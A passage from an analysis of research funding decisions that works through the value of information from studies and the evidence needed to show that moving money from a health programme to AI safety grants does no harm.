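A study is worth paying for only if it could change the decision. Suppose the new programme, whose corrected estimate is 12 units per $1 million, is equally likely to produce 15 or 9. Without more evidence, the funder should keep the existing programme, which produces 13.

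A perfect study would have a 50% chance of finding that the new programme produces 15 units per $1 million, in which case switching would gain 2 units per $1 million. The average gain is therefore 1 unit per $1 million. If the funder has $10 million to move, the study is worth 10 units, which the existing programme would produce for about $770,000.

Real studies are sometimes wrong. If this one is right 80% of the time, a favourable result raises the expected return to 13.8 units, and the study is worth about $310,000. If it is right only 60% of the time, a favourable result raises the expected return to only 12.6 units, so the funder would still keep the existing programme and the study is worth nothing. In this example, a study has to be right more than two-thirds of the time to be worth anything.

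The amount at stake matters just as much. For a $1 million round, the 80% study is worth about $31,000, which might not cover the cost of following refused applicants for two years. For a funder allocating $100 million, it is worth about $3.1 million. Large funders therefore have the most reason to pay for such studies, and small ones could contribute by keeping and sharing their scores.

Waiting for results has a downside too. A two-year study of safety grants may finish after AI systems have changed so much that its findings no longer apply. A funder can reduce that downside by continuing to make grants while the study runs, as in a partial lottery.

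### Showing that the other goal does not lose

Showing that a reallocation is an improvement takes as much evidence about the goal that loses money as about the goal that gains it, and failing to detect a loss doesn't show that there was none. Suppose a health agency moves $1 million out of a programme that seemed to have money to spare. The number of treatments falls by an estimated 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 4% fall to a 2% rise. The fall isn't statistically significant, but a 4% loss is still plausible.

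The funder should decide beforehand the largest loss it would treat as no loss, and ask people who care about health whether they agree. If the limit is 1%, the whole interval has to exclude losses of 1% or more. Even if the true effect is zero, the interval has to shrink from 3 points on either side to less than 1, which takes more than nine times as much data.

It is often easier to look for a better use of the safety money without changing the health budget. When an improvement depends on a swap between budgets, the evidence has to cover both moves, because health may lose money in one budget without getting the promised gain in the other.

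An analyst can write down the following tests before any money moves.

| Question | Supports the change | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the new grant cause better results? | Winners of a draw do clearly better than losers | Losers do just as well |
| Does it beat what it replaces? | The new programme stays ahead after correction for the optimizer's curse | Its lead disappears |
| Does total funding for the work rise? | Other funders keep paying | Another funder withdraws the same amount |
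| Does the result depend on the proxy? | It holds for people trained and for people still in the field | It reverses when the measure changes |
| Is the other goal safe? | The whole confidence interval lies above the agreed limit | The interval includes a larger loss, or nobody measured it |
| Will both halves of a swap happen? | Each owner can lawfully move the money and has set a date | One budget can't move, or repayment depends on a forecast |
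| Does any unlisted goal suffer? | People who work on related goals have looked and found no harm | The money comes from a programme that also served biosecurity or training |
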